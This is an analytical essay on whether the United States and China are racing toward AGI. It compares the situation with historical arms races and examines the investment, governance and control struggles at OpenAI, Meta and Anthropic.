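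A bigger lead may also make the country behind more reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two countries. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, two equally capable countries face a trust dilemma and may both pause. But if one is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both are equally careful, it pauses whatever the other does, while the country behind races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Anthropic would answer that without enough chips, China couldn't catch up however reckless it was. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

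Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead to make AI safer, as Aschenbrenner hoped. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires that China not start a war before the United States succeeds, and that it then accept American terms or be easy to disarm. Rendall and colleagues add, citing *Against racing to AGI*, that spies might steal the technology and erase the lead.

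In her paper in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. This fits her fear of a long and uncertain approach to AGI. But faster development also leaves less time to solve the safety problems.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter enemies armed with advanced AI, whoever develops it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this made coming second less painful, it would also reduce the advantage of coming first. In the first example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from haste to 7.5, which is less than the loss of 10. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, even though AGI is no less dangerous.

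### Is China racing?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would do better to accelerate whether or not China was racing, but in a trust dilemma its best choice depends heavily on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was yet under way when they wrote *Against racing to AGI* in 2025, though they noted that OpenAI and other companies were using the threat of losing to China to argue against regulation.

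Several writers think Americans largely invented the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction. Almost all of the story's promoters are in the West, and many stand to gain from the investment and lax regulation it encourages. On this view, the real race is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

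The Cairo Review's essay adds that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. China's military can still use their products. According to Anthropic, it is buying commercially developed AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a military can want better drones without trying to reach AGI first.

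China is spending heavily on AI. Anthropic says that the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though the company's ambitions may not be the government's. The official "AI+" programme emphasises adopting AI across the economy and government, which fits the idea that China is more interested in using AI widely than in inventing AGI first. China's developers have also published many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a race for sole possession of AGI, though Anthropic thinks they are becoming less open.

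This evidence shows that China's government wants to be strong in AI, but it doesn't clearly show that the government is trying to reach AGI first whatever the risk. It's harder to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't race because it is short of advanced chips. If the shortage is holding it back, it might start racing once it had enough chips. A secret project is also possible, although it would need a great many chips and would be hard to hide.

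### What the two governments believe

American governments have believed for some time that there is much to gain from winning the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who reported that President Biden's senior officials privately described every move as an attempt to keep China from getting ahead. Trump's 2025 plan for AI has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

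Washington's view of the danger has changed more. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain and several set up safety institutes. Surveys suggest the public is worried. In one that Roussel and his co-authors cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But we can't infer from the public's worry how a president would weigh that danger against losing to China.

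China's leaders have shown some concern too. China signed the Bletchley declaration and in February 2025 presented its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI. But Anthropic says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. According to the Cairo Review's essay, officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

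The two governments might therefore think they are in different games. Suppose the United States sees the payoffs in the second row of the table and China sees those in the third. The United States will accelerate regardless of what China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but if it expects the United States to accelerate, it gets 30 by accelerating and only 10 by holding back. So a race will start if even one government believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and the other knows it believes this.

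If the American government wrongly believed that China was racing, its response could lead China to start. *Who's Driving?* (2025) lists secrecy about models and restrictions on chip exports among the early signs that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma. Chinese leaders might take such measures as proof that the United States won't hold back, even if American officials intend them only to buy time for safety. Aschenbrenner's lead and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months both depend on China being unable to act on that conclusion.

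## What do past arms races show?

Models of contests predict that rivals spend more as the prize grows, and that a stronger rival may lead the others to try harder or to give up. Both have happened. Britain outbuilt Germany in battleships until Germany eased off, whereas the first American atomic bombs led Stalin to greatly expand his own small project. In all the best-known races, governments spent heavily once they believed the stakes were high, and they were often badly wrong about what their rivals were doing. But these cases are few, and they are famous because they became races, so they don't show how often high stakes lead to one.

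### Battleships before 1914

In 1898 Germany passed the first of several laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted at least two German battleships for every three British ones. He thought that would deter a blockade and make Britain treat Germany as an equal world power. Britain had more to lose, because its people got over half of their calories from abroad and defeat at sea could have starved them.

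Even so, Britain was slow to respond. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906. That year the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and well armed that it made every earlier one second-rate. Britain briefly had the only such ship, but its own huge fleet lost much of its value. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, counts 39 first-rate British ships in 1898 against eight German ones, a lead of almost five to one. Between 1906 and 1915 the lead averaged only about 1.7 to one. A leader's breakthrough can help its followers if it makes the leader's past investments obsolete.

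Britain and Germany both increased their naval spending before the First World War. *Great Britain and Germany*, an article from 1909, puts the German fleet's average cost at £4.6 million a year in 1889–98 and £10.9 million in 1899–1908. In Hansard (1912), the record of Parliament's debates, Winston Churchill put Germany's naval estimates for 1911–12 at £22.0 million. Britain was spending twice as much, and its budget grew by 69% between 1907–08 and 1913–14, from £31.3 million to £52.8 million, according to figures in Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*.

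Some of that increase went on more expensive ships. HMS Dreadnought cost £1.85 million, while HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million. Britain's entire naval budget would have bought about 17 Dreadnoughts in 1907–08 but only 13 Queen Elizabeths in 1913–14.

Britain and Germany misread each other. In the autumn of 1908 Britain's naval attaché in Berlin warned that the Germans had started on one more battleship than planned. The reason was that a Danzig shipyard had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. By 1909 many in Britain suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its whole programme, and the British government, which had wanted to spend less on the navy, ordered eight battleships. Germans feared a surprise British attack on their fleet. Tirpitz probably made the most damaging mistake when he assured the Kaiser that the 1908 law, which raised construction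 from three large ships a year to four, would look small and harmless.

Germany couldn't keep up with the British response, and Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnought-type ships built or under construction to Germany's 26. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided almost as soon as it started, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it. They had plenty of support at home from shipbuilders, newspapers and a popular navy league. In the winter of 1911–12 the German government finally shifted its priority from battleships to the army.

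Germany's slowdown in battleship building looks like the discouragement effect, but Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, gives other reasons too. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and the 1911 crisis over Morocco had suggested that the navy was a poor way to put pressure on other countries. Germany also didn't save the money. The six European great powers raised their military spending by about 50% between 1908 and 1913, with most of the increase going to their armies, so the rivalry wasn't easing even though the naval race had slowed.

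### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Britain couldn't afford to build one in the middle of a war, so in 1943 it merged its project into America's much larger Manhattan Project. The United States spent about $2 billion on it. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) puts the cost at 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

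By then the Germans had dropped out. In June 1942 their physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought that an atomic bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for ordinary weapons. A bomb would have been worth a great deal to Hitler, but his government spent little on it because it didn't think Germany could build one in time.

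The Americans didn't know this. Belfield and Ruhl don't blame the scientists for starting the project, since they had so little information, but it continued after the fear behind it had gone. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

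By that time the bomb had other uses. It could help to defeat Japan, and it might give the United States more power over the Soviet Union after the war. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who led the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The government had already paid for the factories, so stopping would have saved less money than in 1942.

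Stalin had run a small bomb project since 1943, with much help from spies. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a far larger one. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin sped up when he fell behind, while Germany eased off in the naval race, probably mainly because coming second was worth much more to Stalin. A second-best battle fleet may have to stay in port, as Germany's did for most of the First World War. But even a few Soviet bombs would end the American monopoly and make an attack on the Soviet Union much more dangerous. Hiroshima had also proved that a bomb would work, which removed the doubt that had held back Germany's bomb program. Spies supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb,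 so the Soviets could copy it. The leader's success thus gave its rival a stronger reason to compete and made competing easier.

The Americans had overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, but they underestimated the Soviet Union's. In the summer of 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for it was mid-1953.

American secrecy created another competitor. Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

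The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but it did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that a few years' lead in a revolutionary technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. AGI might speed up its own improvement and could be useful in far more ways than a bomb.

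### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles and might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

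The missile gap in 1961 was in America's favour. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who wrote that a secret American estimate that year put the Soviet total at four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about 40. The declassified September 1961 estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, so Ellsberg's figure may be too low, but the United States was well ahead either way.

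The American army and navy had doubted that the missile gap existed, but officials sidelined their objections. The air force, which operated the long-range missiles, had the most to gain from believing in it. Kennedy's government knew by the autumn of 1961 that the gap did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

The Soviet Union then built so many missiles that it overtook the United States in numbers around 1970. A false fear may have helped produce this real threat. Khrushchev's bluff seems to have backfired, and the Soviets had been forced to retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they were much weaker. But American numbers stayed level after 1967 while Soviet numbers kept growing, which doesn't fit the idea that each side simply reacted to the other. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the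 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who used detailed data to dispute the common view that the United States had driven the race. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official and may not be neutral, but War on the Rocks also traces three Cold War studies to growing worries that this "action-reaction" model had misled American policy.

Military budgets have domestic as well as foreign causes, so a government that slows its buildup can't count on its rival to slow down too. If it speeds up instead, it may not be the cause of everything its rival does next.

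### The race to the Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and six weeks later Kennedy proposed to land an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. The two countries were competing mainly for prestige, though rockets also had military uses. Kennedy chose the Moon partly because a landing was so difficult that the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter less.

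NASA, the American space agency, spent about $0.7 billion in 1961, or 0.9% of the federal budget, and $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4%. By 1969, the year of the Moon landing, its spending had fallen to $4.3 billion, or 2.3%. NASA had already paid for most of the rockets and launch sites, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money. The United States was still trying to win the race to the Moon, but more spending would no longer have raised its chances much.

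The Soviet leadership didn't formally commit to a Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy. Its giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. Few outsiders knew how seriously the Soviets were trying, and once the Americans had landed, Soviet officials denied that they had ever been in the race. The Soviets could give up without much harm, because a second landing would have brought them little glory and losing had not put their country in danger.

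In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues contrast the Moon race with the race for AGI, where they think falling behind could be catastrophic. If they are right, a losing state would behave more like Stalin in 1945 than like the Soviet leaders who gave up on reaching the Moon. If AGI turns out to matter mainly for prestige and profit, losers should find it much easier to stop. But prestige projects can also be very expensive. At its peak, NASA took a far larger share of the US federal budget than it does today, for a prize with little direct economic value.

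### Do arms races make war more likely?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with three of the other 71.

These figures overstate the connection. Wallace counted each pair of enemies in the two world wars separately, so most of the 26 wars were parts of just two conflicts. In 1983, Paul Diehl used a different sample and a different measure of arms races, and found a much weaker link. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a military build-up on both sides ended in war (25%), compared with ten of the 74 others (14%). With so few wars, that difference could easily be due to chance. In the 1990s, Susan Sample found that build-ups went together with escalation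 before 1945 but not afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that arms races cause wars, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm. All three studies also look only at disputes that occurred, so their data would miss cases where a build-up deterred a country from starting one.

Historians are similarly divided about the role of the arms race in the outbreak of war in 1914. 1914-1918-online says that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war, but made Britain and Germany more hostile to each other and left less room for diplomacy. Skold also sees only an indirect link, since Germany had largely abandoned the naval race by 1914. Military Strategy Magazine argues that the arms race resulted from the great powers' strategies and did not drive them to war.

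Stevenson thinks the race on land mattered more, and compares it with two earlier ones. The race between France and Prussia in 1866–70 and the race of 1910–14 both ended in war, but the race of 1887–93 did not. In all three, German generals feared that their rivals were about to overtake them. German military advisers judged their army ready in both 1870 and 1914, and in 1914 they expected Russia's new railways and larger army to turn the military balance against Germany within about three years.

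In 1887 the head of the German army wanted to attack Russia for much the same reason. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, overruled him. The generals also increasingly doubted that they could win quickly, because the French had built so many fortresses, and the diplomatic crises soon died down. Stevenson therefore sees the most danger when one side is about to overtake the other, but doesn't think this makes war inevitable. He suggests watching for similar moments as China narrows its military gap with the United States.

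### How these cases can mislead

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against believing too readily in new arms races. They fear that such mistakes are especially likely with AI, and cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can easily fake progress in AI and trick its rivals into chasing something unachievable. An AI demonstration may only have to work once, on examples its makers picked, whereas a fake missile base has to look right from the air.

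The warning is fair, but Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which Americans overestimated an enemy. The Soviet bomb and Sputnik both came sooner than most Americans had expected, and a government that dismissed every alarm would have been wrong about both. Belfield and Ruhl also wrote in 2022 that the United States and its allies dominated AI research and talent and had no need to panic about an "AI gap", but by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the American leaders on public tests. That doesn't prove that China is racing, but it shows that a comfortable lead can shrink within a few years.

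Their practical advice is more convincing. They want governments to collect good intelligence on what rivals can and intend to do, and to listen to officials who disagree. They also accept that some sprints for new weapons are justified.

A harder problem is that famous races aren't a fair sample. Governments that consider a race and decide against it usually leave only a few memos, so those cases are easier to overlook. Historians also disagree about which build-ups count as races. Stevenson notes that three scholars who identified a Franco-German race after 1870 disagreed about its dates and about whether it belonged on the standard list.

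Several races that seemed likely never happened, or stopped early. Around 1900 Britain let the American navy grow without trying to match it. Britain, the United States and Japan began competing in battleships after the First World War, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of that competition. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden had the skills to build a bomb and worked on one for years, then gave up in the 1960s. Nuclear weapons were very valuable, but most countries that could have competed for them chose not to, often because an ally protected them or because they feared provoking a neighbour.

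Escalation looks like a much less automatic response to higher stakes when we include the countries that stayed out of arms races. From the cases of Tirpitz, Stalin and Kennedy alone, we would conclude that higher stakes almost always bring escalation. We can't calculate how often they do, because nobody has a complete list of the races that might have happened.

### Weapons programmes and companies

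Battleships, atomic bombs and Moon rockets earned no money from ordinary customers. Governments paid for them with taxes, so these projects competed for funding with pensions, tanks and everything else in the budget. Germany's leaders could cut the navy's share when they decided that the army mattered more, and Congress could cut NASA's.

AI differs from the weapons in past arms races because companies build it mainly for civilian markets. Duettmann and colleagues expected the promise of profit to make AGI more likely to spread than nuclear weapons were. If the American and Chinese governments stopped fearing each other, AI companies would still have customers and competitors, and they would probably keep spending. Demand for battleships would have nearly disappeared if rival governments had stopped fearing each other.

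Private firms played some part in earlier arms races. Before 1866 the German firm Krupp sold artillery to both Prussia and Austria, and it agreed only very reluctantly to stop making sales that the Prussian government opposed. But Stevenson finds that business lobbying did little to drive the land arms races, though it mattered more in the naval ones. Arms makers depended on government orders, whereas AI companies have many other buyers and so can grow powerful without a government deciding that they should.

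Governments also find it harder to tell what their rivals are doing with AI than with earlier weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, while nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. British officials misjudged Germany's naval plans in 1909 even though anyone could eventually count the ships. An American official who sees a new Chinese data centre may not know whether it will be used for online shopping, military work or an attempt to reach AGI first, and its owners may not have decided yet.

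In one respect, however, AI has become more like the older races. In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues thought falling costs might let even small groups build AGI. That now looks much less likely because the largest training runs need huge data centres, which few organisations can pay for and which are easier to find than small laboratories.

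## How have companies, founders and investors fought for control?

Governments paid for past arms races with taxes, but companies and their investors have paid for most AI development so far. Their spending has risen enormously since 2020, as models of contests would predict, though ordinary demand for AI explains much of the increase. The fiercest struggles for control have taken place inside companies. In the best-known one, at OpenAI in 2023, a board with full legal power lost to a chief executive who had the support of staff and investors. AI companies have also spent money on elections, but it's much harder to show that they have gained anything from it.

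### What the industry has spent

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the largest data centres that AI runs on. Their financial reports show that their combined investment in buildings and equipment was flat from 2022 to 2023 and then rose sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what the four spent in all of 2024. In January 2026 they expected to invest at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion.

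Nvidia's sales have grown even faster. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the chipmaker's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, almost 25 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2020.

| Year | Investment by the four companies | Nvidia's revenue, August to October | OpenAI's valuation at a share sale that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 billion | $4.7 billion | – |
| 2021 | about $130 billion | $7.1 billion | – |
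| 2022 | about $150 billion | $5.9 billion | – |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | $18.1 billion | $29 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | $35.1 billion | $157 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | $57.0 billion | $500 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (forecast) | $115.8 billion | $852 billion |

Not all of this investment is for AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter of 2026.

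Investors have put more and more money into AI developers. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put both companies at close to $1 trillion.

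Training costs are harder to establish because developers rarely publish them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that training GPT-4 had cost about $40 million in hardware and energy. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued.

OpenAI's founders expected AGI to require far less investment. In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI later published, its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. The four big technology companies now invest $10 billion about every five days.

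### Who joined and who dropped out

In 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had about 100,000. In early 2018 Musk wrote that without dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He later told OpenAI to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

OpenAI had less to spend than Google, but it raised money from Microsoft and overtook Google in chatbots within five years. Although Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, OpenAI made better use of it. This suggests that the contest was then closer to a lottery than to an auction, which the highest bidder always wins, but OpenAI still needed a very rich partner to stay in it.

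Several other developers have since joined the competition. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot nearly caught up with the leading American companies. Most companies that fell behind have joined stronger ones. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its chief executive. Amazon and Google soon made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Google merged its two AI labs in 2023, and xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026.

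This broadly fits the version of the contest model in which the cost of entry rises with the prize. There are only a few more serious contestants than in 2020, and most of the extra money has come from companies that were already rich. Each of the four companies in the table has increased its investment at least fivefold.

Meta doesn't fit the discouragement effect, in which weaker contestants cut back. After its Llama 4 model disappointed developers in April 2025, it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and offered enormous pay packages to rivals' researchers. But unlike the start-ups that sold themselves, Meta had plenty of money and wasn't hopelessly behind.

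### Are they racing or just meeting demand?

The simplest explanation for the investment is that customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand in the October results of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and the latest count for Amazon and Google was zero. This is weak evidence, because executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about revenue. A data centre is also useful outside the contest, since a company that falls behind can still rent it out.

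AI sales don't yet justify the investment in AI. Campaign Legal Center puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025, and by some measures above $100 billion in 2026. Data centres last for years, so revenue doesn't have to match investment straight away, but it is still far short. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. In January 2026 Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of cloud orders.

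The companies had a great deal of cash from their existing businesses to invest. Cheap borrowing is a poor explanation for the boom, because investment grew only moderately in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, and took off only after the US central bank had raised them above 5%. The companies' spare cash is now shrinking. Fitzgerald calculates that the amount left to the four after investment fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. If shareholders and lenders lose patience, the companies may have to slow their investment, however valuable AGI looks.

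The companies may also be too optimistic. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are watching closely for returns. Overoptimism would explain heavy spending as well as rivalry does, and the two can occur together because a company that overestimates its chances in a crowded contest has more reason to enter it.

The best evidence of racing is that executives describe spending too little as more dangerous than spending too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said so in 2024. In 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the bigger risk. Amazon makes a more commercial argument, but concedes that spreading the investment over 25 years "might be more convenient". Companies are probably building mostly to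 meet demand, and hurrying partly because of rivalry. More money doesn't always let them build faster. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Some investors have also protected themselves against backing the wrong company. In November 2025, Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. An investor with shares in both companies gains much less when one beats the other, so it has less to gain from a win than either company's founders do.

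### Musk and the fear of an AGI dictatorship

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to keep a single company from controlling AGI. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman's first plan for the new lab would have required its board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

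In 2017 OpenAI's founders realised that donations wouldn't pay for the computing power they needed, and they began negotiating over a company that could take investment. Musk demanded majority ownership and control. According to a court filing against him (OpenAI, 2025), he said he needed most of the equity because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. In September he had his wealth manager register a new company before the others had agreed to his terms.

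The filing gives only OpenAI's side, but the emails it quotes are good evidence of what the founders feared at the time. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind lab, could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that they shared his worry, so they shouldn't create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They didn't fully trust Altman either. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they asked him in the same email whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

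Musk sought control because he feared a rival would have it, and this frightened his partners in turn. The negotiations could therefore fail even if none of the four founders wanted a dictatorship. Something similar happens between states that want only to be safe from each other.

Musk then proposed to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which could pay for the research. The others refused, and in February 2018 he left the board. By then he had hired an OpenAI engineer for Tesla, and he tried to recruit more. He had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but contributed only $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

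In 2019 OpenAI compromised by creating a company whose investors could earn profits up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion later that year.

### The board that lost

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They answered to no shareholders and had the legal right to dismiss him. But Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the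 board.

In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed in a reply published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, writing that a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual". Musk was partly right, because in 2023 hundreds of employees acting together did have that power.

Employees may not keep this leverage for long. A threat to resign works because a developer can't continue without its researchers, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up much of their work. If AI could do nearly all of it, control of a developer would become more valuable, and a mass resignation would do far less damage, so whoever controlled the chips and the models could ignore the staff.

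### Restructuring OpenAI, and Musk's attempt to stop it

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would give up control and keep only a minority stake (ProMarket, 2025). OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after objections from former employees, Musk and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would keep control of a public benefit corporation, a business that must also pursue a stated social purpose, but the cap on profits would be removed. Altman told Fortune (2025) that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

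OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint the business's directors. The nonprofit stayed in control, but investors gained a claim on unlimited profits. The directors will also remember that staff and investors disagreed with the board in 2023.

Musk tried to stop the restructuring with a bid and a lawsuit. In February 2025, he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer and called it a "sham bid" in its filing, but a high public bid could have made the restructuring more expensive by raising the price the nonprofit should accept for giving up control. The lawsuit was the greater threat. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

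At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was trying to slow a rival. Musk denied this, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the timing of his filings did little to dispel the suspicion. The jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and their verdict cleared the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

Musk got the control he wanted at a different company, xAI. The 2017 dispute kept him from controlling OpenAI but eventually gave it another well-funded rival. Many people in AI safety have supported spreading control among more actors, but in most models of the race, adding competitors also increases the danger.

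### Keeping control as outside money grows

Developers need so much capital that founders can easily lose control to investors. Meta and Anthropic have protected themselves in almost opposite ways.

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 have 130 votes and the other 87 have 87. Meta could issue 43 new ordinary shares for every 100 existing ones before he lost his majority. Other shareholders who dislike what he spends on AI can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

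Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Some big investors have no votes. Google, for example, owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seat. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules governing the trust without the trustees' consent.

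Meta's system keeps investors out more effectively, but it is very close to what Sutskever and Brockman feared, because nobody can dismiss the person in charge. The trust spreads power more widely, but it has not yet faced a public crisis like OpenAI's. Its trustees might also find that their legal power has little effect if the staff and the main suppliers of computing power side with the chief executive. ProMarket quotes the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, whose view is even bleaker: he looked for a governance mechanism that could keep a company to its social purpose and found none.

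### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

AI companies have also spent more to influence the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

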